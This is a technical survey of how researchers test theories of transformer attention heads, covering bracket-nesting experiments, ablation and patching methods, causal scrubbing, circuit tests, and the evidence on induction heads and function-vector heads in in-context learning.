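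The experiment used 270 models with one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Each combination had 15 runs with different initial weights or data orders. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they differed on the test strings. Sixty-six models accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had one layer. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires, and all of these had two or three layers.

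To predict the outcome, Li and colleagues looked only at attention on ordinary strings. A string can't be properly nested if its bracket depth is negative anywhere, so they checked whether a head's attention from the end of the string separated positions of negative depth from the rest. They called the head hierarchical if a single attention threshold separated the two kinds of position perfectly in at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

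Models with a hierarchical head usually followed the nesting rule. The number of layers and the weight decay also affect which rule a model learns, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison within each combination of the two. In every combination with mixed outcomes, the median accuracy of the models without a hierarchical head was no higher than the bottom quartile of the models with one. This large difference shows that attention provides information about which rule a model learned beyond what the training settings provide.

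They then replaced all the attention in each model with uniform attention. On ordinary strings, accuracy fell by only 0.5% on average. On the test strings, the effect depended on the type of head:

- Some heads always favour positions of negative depth. In models with such heads, uniform attention lowered accuracy under the nesting rule, so attention had been supporting it.
- Others favour positions whose depth has the same sign as the depth at the end of the string. In models with these heads, uniform attention raised accuracy, so attention had been working against the rule.

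The test strings all end at depth zero, so heads of the second type attend to the positions that look acceptable and away from those that make the string invalid, which would explain why these heads are harmful. Yet both types predicted the nesting rule about equally well. Li and colleagues suggest that the harmful heads may be a side effect of learning the rule. Once an earlier layer computes depth, every later head has access to it, including heads that do nothing useful with it.

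The contrast between the two types held only when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, which is the basis of the prediction, uniform attention tended to lower test accuracy for both types. A quarter of the sign-matching heads changed type between the two kinds of string. The main ablation also flattens every head at once, so it can't show exactly what a single head contributes. Flattening one head at a time produced the same trend, but a weaker one.

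Even so, a theory can use an attention pattern to correctly predict how a model will treat new inputs, although the model barely depends on that pattern for familiar ones. In the study, the ablation's effects on ordinary and test strings had a correlation of only 0.24, so a model that still works with uniform attention on familiar data may depend on its learned attention for other inputs.

### What a failed match refutes

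Suppose a theory predicts a pattern, and well-trained models do not have it. Three different claims could be at stake:

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer can solve the task this way | One working construction | A proof that no such construction exists |
| Training finds this solution | Its frequency over many runs | Successful runs without it |
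| Every successful model has this pattern | A proof | One successful model without it |

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) builds a transformer by hand for one type of bracket nested at most two deep. The transformer marks adjacent brackets that match, ignores them, and then marks the pairs that have become adjacent. The construction relies on idealised attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. It would be a valid solution even if no trained model worked this way, so failing to find the pattern in trained models does not refute it, but its validity also gives no reason to expect the pattern in a trained model.

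Most theories of attention in trained models make the second claim, often implicitly, and a failed match is direct evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs. If none of 40 independent runs has the pattern, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of runs under those conditions would have it. If there is only one run and it lacks the pattern, the share could be as high as 95%. The conclusion applies only to the conditions tested, because changing them can change the solution a model learns. In Li and colleagues' experiment, none of the 90 one-layer models learned the nesting rule, while most of the two-layer models came close to it.

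A match can also fail because the researcher looked at the wrong head, or because the model carries out the predicted algorithm in its value vectors and MLP, as a balanced model with uniform attention does. Such a failure refutes the claim about attention but does not show whether the model tracks which brackets are open.

The claims differ in how far they extend beyond small models. A larger transformer can represent every solution that a smaller one of the same design can, so Wen and colleagues' proof that attention need not be stack-like also applies to larger models of that design. Findings about how often training produces each solution do not carry over in the same way. Li and colleagues expect that random variation between runs and the role of single heads may matter less at larger scales. A theory that fails in 40 small bracket models could still describe a bracket head in Pythia-1B,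 but showing this would require evidence from Pythia-1B.

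## Changing the attention pattern to see whether the model uses it

Anyone with Pythia-1B's weights can change what a head attends to and see whether the predictions change, whereas few researchers can train the model forty times. In 2019, researchers disagreed about what such experiments show. They studied much simpler networks than today's transformers, but the arguments on both sides still apply.

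### The dispute over attention as explanation

The networks were recurrent, reading each text word by word in both directions and computing a vector for each word that also reflected the words around it. They averaged these vectors using one set of attention weights, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. Researchers often presented the words with the largest weights as the reason for the prediction.

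Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if very different weights give the same prediction, the original weights can't be the reason for it. They changed only the weights in the averaging step of trained networks. One method shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For each text, another method searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights seemed to emphasise "waste". Weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same prediction, and shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

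In many texts, the search found weights almost as different from the originals as two distributions can be. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights did alter positive predictions. Jain and Wallace suspect that those predictions depend on a few telltale words.

They also compared the weights with a standard measure of importance, based on how much a small change to each word affects the output. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in simpler networks whose word vectors contain nothing about neighbouring words. The difference suggests that the weights can mislead because a word's vector can include information from other words. The vector at "was" may already contain information from "waste", so a network can attend to "was" while relying on "waste". Transformers have the same problem in every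 layer after the first.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a trained network computes its weights from the text, and that Jain and Wallace had not shown that any network would compute the alternatives. They ran four experiments:

- They trained networks with uniform attention, to see whether the tasks needed attention at all.
- They trained eight networks from different random seeds, to see how much attention varies anyway.
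- They trained an adversary, a complete network rewarded for matching the original's predictions while attending differently.
- They gave the resulting weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation, to see whether the weights pick out useful words.

The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. The last three columns refer to the simple model.

| Dataset | Recurrent, learned attention | Recurrent, uniform attention | Simple, uniform weights | Simple, learned weights | Simple, adversary's weights |
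|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On two further datasets, both of news texts, uniform attention did almost as well as learned attention (0.960 versus 0.964 on one). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these because changing the attention in a task that doesn't need it is weak evidence about attention elsewhere. On the other four, the learned weights helped the simple model, and the adversary's weights worked much worse in three. The exception was anaemia, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original weights.

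The adversaries support Jain and Wallace's main observation, since they kept the original accuracy with clearly different attention on all four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that researchers should therefore hesitate to read attention as the one true explanation. But the result doesn't show that the learned weights are arbitrary, because a network may still use its own attention even if another network can attend elsewhere and be as accurate. Binary classification may also make it unusually easy to find different attention that works, since a model reading a 179-word review assigns 179 weights but outputs only one number. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the trained adversary on question answering and on inference between sentences, and the adversary failed to produce different attention.

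The uniform networks were trained with uniform attention from the start, so their accuracy shows only what the task requires. Testing whether a trained model uses its attention requires changing the attention without retraining the model.

### Putting the theory's pattern into the head

The direct test of a predicted pattern changes a head's attention weights and nothing else about the head. Suppose a theory predicts the pattern $P$ for a given text. The researcher runs the model as usual, but the chosen head uses $P$ in place of $A$:

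$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} P_{ij}\, v_j$$

The head still reads the model's own values and writes through its own output matrix, and later layers work with whatever results. The researcher then compares three losses, for the intact model, for the model with the head's output set to zero, and for the model with the theory's pattern. The share of the ablation loss that the theory recovers is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{P}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

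If the losses are 2.00, 2.10 and 2.02, removing the head costs 0.10 and the theory's pattern wins back 0.08, so $R$ is 80%. Whether this is impressive depends on how other patterns do in the same test. The numbers here are invented:

| Pattern in the head | Loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The head's own | 2.00 | 100% |
| The theory's | 2.02 | 80% |
| Fixed positional average | 2.02 | 80% |
| Uniform | 2.04 | 60% |
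| None (output set to zero) | 2.10 | 0% |

Setting the output to zero removes the head's values along with its attention, so almost any pattern that restores the values can recover some of the lost performance. Uniform attention recovers 60%, and the fixed average, the cell-by-cell baseline described earlier, recovers 80%, the same as the theory's pattern. If the theory claims that the head finds matching brackets, this tie means that adding bracket matching recovers nothing beyond what the average does. A loss of 2.005 would have been good evidence for the theory, because its pattern would then have closed three quarters of the gap that the average left.

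If the theory is about position, a tie with the head's own average pattern would be a success, provided the decay rate was derived in advance. A pattern that decays at a fixed rate, whatever the tokens, is unlikely to beat that average. The more important comparison is with a pattern that decays at the wrong rate, such as 0.25 instead of 0.55.

The loss should be measured at the positions the theory is about. If one token in fifty is a closing bracket, a rise of 0.5 in the loss on those tokens raises the average loss by only 0.01. When ablating the head barely changes the loss, $R$ is a ratio of two small, noisy numbers, so the losses themselves are more informative. If the theory excludes the attention sink, the test also needs a rule for handling it. One option is to keep the head's own weight on the sink and distribute the rest according to the theory, provided the rival patterns keep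 the same sink weight.

### Attention that stays the same for every text

A fixed average can replace a model's attention patterns with only a modest loss in performance. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced all the attention patterns in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in two sizes each, with their averages. They kept the models frozen and trained a classifier on top of them for each of six tasks. Scores fell by 8% on average and never by more than 20%. Replacing only the half of the heads that depended least on the text usually lowered scores only slightly and sometimes raised them.

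The 8% comes from comparing the altered models with intact ones. Hassid and colleagues also report scores for the base version of RoBERTa with no attention, so recovery can be calculated as before. The last column below gives the share that the average patterns recover, calculated from the rounded scores.

| Task | Own patterns | Average patterns | Fixed decay | No attention | Recovered by average |
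|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Names of people and places | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Inference between sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 25% |

For inference, the average patterns lower the score from 0.78 to 0.69, which means they recover only a quarter of what attention adds. In the "fixed decay" column, every head has the same pattern, in which weight falls with distance. On four of the six tasks, this does about as well as no attention. Attention in these heads is therefore largely positional for some purposes, but a single decay curve for all heads leaves out most of what matters about it.

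The classifier was trained from scratch for each version, so it could partly adapt to the altered attention. The stronger models also lost more performance when their attention was made constant, so the result may not hold for today's much stronger models.

Newer experiments mostly fix the attention before or during training. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) describes designs in which queries and keys come from random vectors or from one fixed passage of text, so the attention pattern is the same for every input. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), a transformer whose query and key weights kept their random starting values predicted text almost as well as an ordinary one and could still form induction heads. Its attention still depended on the tokens. A model whose random attention was the same for every text did notably worse.

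In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 124 million parameters and, halfway through training, replaced the attention patterns of some heads with each head's average pattern. They chose the quarter of heads whose patterns varied least between texts, then continued training. The final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention. This increase nearly doubled when they chose heads at random within the same layers. Using the average patterns also worked better than removing the same heads, given the same number of training tokens.

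These results don't show that the replaced heads had been following their averages. Patterns with random positional preferences did nearly as well as the averages at replacement rates up to 25%, presumably because the rest of the model adapted during the remaining training. A theory's pattern would probably have passed this test even if it were wrong.

The same study does offer a useful positional baseline for finished models. It describes each pattern by one number $a_j$ per source position and one number $c_d$ per distance:

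$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_j + c_{i-j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{a_m + c_{i-m}}}$$

A large $a_1$ produces a sink on the first token, and values of $c_d$ that decrease linearly with distance produce exponential decay. Because each row is normalized separately, the formula avoids the error that short rows introduce when attention is averaged by distance. A theory whose predicted pattern depends on the text should recover more loss than the best pattern of this form.

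### Causal scrubbing

An average pattern removes all the variation between texts. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, removes only the variation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant. It works as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of steps, and say which part of the model carries out each step.
2. For each part, state which feature of the text determines what it contributes.
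3. Run the model on a text, but give each part the value it has on another text, chosen at random from those that share this feature. Parts that the hypothesis leaves out get values from any text at all.
4. Apply the same rule to the inputs of each part, working back from the output towards the tokens.
5. Compare the resulting loss with that of the intact model and with the loss when every swap is unrestricted.

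One hypothesis is that a head's attention at `x` depends only on where the unmatched opening bracket is, and that the head copies only that bracket's type. To test this on `( [ ] x`, we can replace the last row of the attention pattern with the last row from `[ ( ) y`, where the unmatched bracket is also at position 1. We can also replace the value at position 1 with the one from `( a b c`, and the values at the other positions with values from any texts. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict `)` as confidently as before.

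Causal scrubbing tests claims that something doesn't matter. A head that attends to the first token in every text would pass the pattern swap, because its pattern never changes. It would fail the value swap on texts such as `x ( [ ] x`, because the token it reads would come from an unrelated text. A hypothesis on which everything matters permits no swaps, so it passes perfectly. To show that the bracket's position does matter, the researcher also has to swap in patterns from texts where the open bracket is elsewhere and find that the loss rises.

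Errors can cancel on average and leave the score high, so the comparison should also cover individual predictions. Causal abstraction, a more formal framework for such swaps, also requires an alignment map from the model's states to the variables of an algorithm.

### Statistical tests of whole circuits

A head rarely works alone. Researchers call the set of heads, MLPs and connections that they hold responsible for a behaviour a circuit. In 2024, Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests of three properties:

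- Sufficiency. Keep the circuit and corrupt everything else, using values from texts that lack the relevant information. Under the strict test, the circuit and the full model should each beat the other about half the time. A looser test asks only that the circuit come closer to the full model than random circuits of the same size.
- Necessity. Corrupt the circuit and keep everything else. Under the strict test, the output should no longer carry any information about what the full model would have predicted. The looser version requires more damage than removing random components causes.
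- Minimality. Remove one connection at a time. Each removal should change the output more than removing an irrelevant connection that the researcher has added at random.

A bracket circuit could pass the looser test of necessity but fail the strict one if other parts of the model still close some brackets without it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity together.

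Passing the test may also give little information about the particular task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. Each example's circuit was the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect, and the task's circuit contained the components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They measured how much of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, and how much more accuracy a model lost on a task without that task's circuit than without another task's. They estimated effects in two ways, so the results are given as pairs of figures.

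| Units in the circuit | Share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost without the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Single neurons in MLPs | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs recur from example to example, but removing one task's circuit hurts performance on the other tasks almost as much as on its own. Removing most of these circuits also did more harm than removing random components, so a random control would have made them look task-specific. To test a claim that a head matches brackets, a better control would be to remove a head that matters for something else. The lack of specificity may come mainly from MLPs, though. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and only three were heads, one of which was an attention sink.

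The choice of method also affects which components end up in a circuit. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either, while the circuits that one method found for different tasks shared 56%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that finding different circuits doesn't necessarily mean that a model performs different computations. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies a token that followed the same words earlier, using common tokens for some extractions and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Circuits also differed between repeated extractions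 with the same kind of token.

The scoring method can hide such differences. A circuit's accuracy can appear up to 85 percentage points higher if the researcher keeps every output of each selected component rather than only the selected connections. Researchers should therefore use the stricter scoring to test a theory that predicts one particular connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not separate token positions, so the models might still attend to rare and common tokens differently.

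### Four tests of what a head does

Even a head that passes a test of necessity may not do what its label says. Philip Quirke, in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four findings that researchers often run together:

1. Necessity: removing the head harms the behaviour.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can read the relevant information from the head's output.
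3. Repair: after ablation, restoring the head's original output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. Transfer: moving the head's output into another prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's task there.

Quirke tested heads in versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The most instructive case was adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen, where removing a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486 nats, a factor of about 1.6. When the leading head alone was ablated, restoring its output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it over the answer repaired only 6%. Quirke could also read information about the task from the selected heads.

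So far, the head appears to determine whether the model adds or subtracts. To test this, Quirke moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But output from a differently worded subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The move had therefore carried over something about the prompt in general, which a study without this control could easily have reported as the transfer of addition.

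Other cases failed more clearly. Restoring one Llama head repaired all the damage on questions about digits, but moving its output to another prompt changed the relevant log-probability by only 0.001. Of the heads and sets of heads that Quirke lists as representative, eight passed the first three tests, and none of those eight passed the fourth.

The full transfer test covered only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task. These combinations include every model and every type of task, but Quirke used 25 items per type, with fixed wording. The heads may also compute the result jointly with MLPs or with one another, in which case moving one head's output would not be enough.

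The negative results also depend on whether the test can detect a transferable state. Quirke checked this by taking a vector known to represent a task and adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task open, which raised success from 26.7% to 80.0%. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task, as the prompts do in the tests of heads. In a small transformer trained for the purpose, a compact state that could override the prompt's instruction formed in one of three training runs. Moving that state raised the override rate from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control, but the state was in the residual stream rather than in a head's output. Neither check shows that the test would have found an instruction carried by a head in Qwen, so Quirke doesn't claim that none exists.

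Failure to transfer doesn't refute a theory of attention either, because a head's output depends on both where it attends and what it copies, and the theory may only concern where it attends. A closer test would apply just the attention pattern from one prompt to the values in another. For example, a bracket head could be given the pattern from a text of the same length whose open bracket is at position 5. The head should then copy from position 5, and the model should become more likely to close whatever bracket is there.

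### How interventions mislead

A head can be important even if removing it has little effect. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one leaves the other. Some later heads also change their output when an earlier head is removed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that the effect of removing a head depends on which others are present, so importance isn't a property of a single head.

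Activation patching in both directions can expose such backups. Suppose either of two heads is enough for the model to close a bracket. Corrupting one of them in an ordinary run changes nothing, so it seems not to matter. But restoring the same head in a run where both are corrupt brings the right answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one is enough to lose the right answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

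Backup heads can also make a wrong theory look correct, because a poor pattern may appear to recover most of the loss when later heads are compensating for it. The researcher can check by holding the later heads' outputs at their values from the intact run, so that they cannot respond to the change. If the recovery falls from 80% to 30%, the later heads supplied much of it. Holding them fixed also blocks any legitimate use they make of the altered head, so the researcher should report both figures.

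Some interventions harm a model's performance because they put it in a state it never otherwise reaches. Setting a head's output to zero is the usual example, and replacing the output with its average reduces the risk. An average attention pattern can be unnatural too. Suppose a head always puts all its weight on one of ten tokens, whose value vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The average pattern puts a tenth of the weight on each token, so the output has length only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. Any damage might come from this weaker output rather than from losing the right token. A pattern from another text of the same length keeps the head's attention concentrated, though possibly on the wrong token. If both replacements do harm and the theory's pattern doesn't, neither problem is likely to explain the harm.

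The opposite error is to credit a model with a route that it doesn't use. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching one direction in a model's activations can do this by waking a dormant pathway. A two-number example shows how. Let an activation be $(a, d)$. The number $a$ is 1 or −1 depending on the input, but nothing later in the model reads it. The number $d$ would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. Now patch the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input with activation $(1,0)$ into one with $(-1,0)$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds $(1,1)$ and the result is

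$$(-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The output changes, which makes the direction seem to carry the information the model uses, even though $d$ never varies in ordinary runs. Patching $a$ alone has no effect because the model doesn't use it, and patching $d$ alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Testing the parts of a direction separately can therefore reveal the problem.

Replacing an attention pattern can mislead in the same way. Suppose a head attends to the sink in every text, and the experiment replaces its pattern with a theory's, which attends to the matching bracket. If the head's OV circuit happens to copy something useful from the bracket, the loss will fall, even though the head never does this in the intact model. A recovery of more than 100%, meaning a loss below the intact model's, is one warning sign. Comparing the theory's pattern with the head's own, row by row, shows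 whether the head ever attends to the bracket. If it never does, it can't be finding the bracket.

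## Induction heads: one claim under several kinds of test

Researchers have applied almost every test described so far to the claim that language models contain induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also argued that these heads may account for most of a model's ability to use its context. The evidence for the copying is strong. The broader claim holds up in some small models, but later experiments have narrowed it considerably for larger ones.

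### How two heads continue a pattern

In the text `red fox saw red`, a model can predict `fox` because `fox` followed `red` before. To copy it, a head at position 4 has to find position 2. What distinguishes position 2 is the token before it, and in the first layer the key at position 2 contains nothing about position 1. The job therefore takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies each token into the residual stream of the next position. Position 2 now holds `fox` together with a record that `red` came before it.
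2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the `red` at position 4. Its QK circuit compares this query with the records of preceding tokens, and position 2 matches.
3. The head's OV circuit copies `fox` from position 2 and raises its score as the next token.

GPT-2 seems to have another way of doing this. An earlier head attends from the second `red` to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head then adds one to this and attends to position 2. The induction head's attention pattern is the same with both methods, so we can't tell from the pattern which one a model uses.

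### Two scores on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties. Prefix matching means the head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Copying means the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to. Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit, so a head can have one property without the other.

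They test both on random tokens. Ordinary text is a poor test, because a model can continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat" just from knowing English, and a head might attend to "sat" because it is a plausible next word. In a random sequence that repeats, only the earlier copy indicates what comes next, and the researcher knows exactly where the head should attend. The test sequence in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) is $N$ random tokens followed by a copy of themselves. The prefix-matching score is the head's average weight on the correct target, taken over every token $k$ of the copy except the last:

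$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

When a five-token sequence is repeated, position 6 has the same token as position 1, so an induction head at position 6 should attend to position 2. A perfect head scores 1. Uniform attention scores about 0.014 when the repeated sequence has $N = 50$ tokens, and a head that always attends to the first token scores 0, because the first token is never the target.

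Because the target is always $N-1$ tokens back, a head that attended 49 tokens back in every text would also score 1 at $N = 50$ without being an induction head. Such a head is unlikely, and varying $N$ would rule it out.

To compute the copying score, Olsson and colleagues convert the head's output directly into changes in next-token scores, then calculate how much of the total increase goes to the attended token, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a head that copies text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying, while a head that helps with translation scored 0.85 and 0.20. The researchers suspect that later layers process the translation head's output before it affects the prediction, which the copying score would not capture.

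Many later studies identify induction heads by prefix matching alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) justifies this with a 2023 finding that nearly all heads contribute to copying, so the copying score separates induction heads from others less clearly. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) accepts that a study should in principle show both prefix matching and copying, but also relies on prefix matching. This method tests where heads attend, but not whether they make the right token more likely.

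Even so, the claim that induction heads exist has replicated well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011. Tom Lieberum, an outside researcher whose comments Olsson and colleagues published, also found heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo that appear to have both properties.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research put ideal attention patterns into the heads of two-layer models without MLPs and measured how much of the ablation loss they recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a pattern that attends only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Allowing matches on the last two tokens as well as the last one recovered another 10%, so even this broader definition leaves out about a quarter of what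 the head's attention contributes. Olsson and colleagues don't report a comparison with the head's average pattern, so it isn't clear how much of the 65% depends on matching tokens.

### The case for a larger role

In-context learning has two common meanings. It can mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. It can also mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more context. Olsson and colleagues use the second meaning and measure how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Later researchers call this the token-loss difference.

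"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 transformers with up to 40 layers. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the loss at the 50th token of the context and the lower loss at the 500th grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve has a bump there. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed neither the sudden growth in the gap nor the bump.

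The models' errors also changed as expected. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model was better after the jump at completing "The Dursleys", which had already appeared. It was worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". This mistake is better evidence than the improvement, since a model that was getting better at everything would not make it.

Timing alone can't show that induction heads cause the jump. Models might be learning at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. The evidence is also weaker for the large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each. They trained each model once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

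A change to the architecture gives a stronger test. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. In `red fox saw red`, the key at `fox` now contains some of `red`, so a single head can find `fox` without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models with mixed keys should show it, and they did. Two-layer models showed the jump earlier than they did without mixed keys. But mixed keys could help any mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the result doesn't show that induction heads in particular cause the jump.

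The ablations are the most direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues froze each small model's attention patterns at their normal values and set one head's output to zero. In models with only attention layers, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads.

A previous-token head contributes to induction by changing where a later head attends. Because this method fixes the attention patterns, it preserves that contribution even after removing the head. The ablations therefore test the induction head but not the full two-head mechanism.

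The token-loss difference, used here to measure in-context learning, can also rise when a model gets worse overall. Removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

The evidence for the large models came from examples rather than ablations. In one test, each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, then gave a number for the type of pair, as in "April frog: 0". A head that copies random sequences put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current line. Spreading attention evenly over earlier lines would put about 25% there, because the four types are equally common. The head can therefore do more than literal copying, but a few such cases don't show how much of in-context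 learning works this way.

Two further arguments connect the small models to the large ones. The weights of small attention-only models show how induction works and why it should help predict later tokens. The curves for induction heads and in-context learning also look alike from the smallest multi-layer models to the largest, so the mechanism may be the same.

Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence by model size for two claims: that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, and that they contribute most of it. For small attention-only models, they rate the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLPs, they rate it as strong and causal for the first claim, but only medium and causal for the second. For large models, they rate it as medium for both, based on correlation and the known mechanism for the first claim and on correlation alone for the second.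 That last grade seems generous, because a shared cause would produce the same correlation.

### Function-vector heads as a rival

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran the ablations that had been missing for large models and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, a rival explanation for in-context learning. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of a task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples.

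To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten examples of a task and shuffled the answers so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the model's output for the correct answer.

Among twelve models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, seven had no overlap between the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

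This correlation can confound an ablation study, because removing many induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation twice, once on the highest-scoring heads of one kind and once excluding any that were also in the top 2% for the other kind. They replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of heads with averages, and ablated random heads as a control. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads.

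| Measure | Model size | Effect of ablation when sparing the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | 70 million | Both kinds matter about equally |
| Few-shot accuracy | Over 1 billion | Removing function-vector heads does clear harm, removing induction heads about as little as random heads |
| Token-loss difference | Under 160 million | Neither kind matters much more than random heads |
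| Token-loss difference | Over 345 million | Induction heads matter more, but the gap narrows with size |

Few-shot learning in the larger models therefore depends mainly on function-vector heads. This contradicts a common reading of the 2022 work more than the work itself, which measured the token-loss difference. Induction heads still affect that difference more than function-vector heads do in the larger models, but this doesn't show that they account for most of it.

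The result for models under 160 million parameters is harder to reconcile with the 2022 ablations, where induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. Yin and Steinhardt used models with MLPs, spared some heads from ablation, replaced the ablated heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, and let later attention patterns change. Any of these differences might explain the discrepancy.

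The comparison also favours function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their effect on few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads by their attention on random tokens. Heads chosen by effect have an advantage even on new tasks. A fairer comparison would also choose induction heads by effect, for example by how much each one helps the model continue a repeated sequence.

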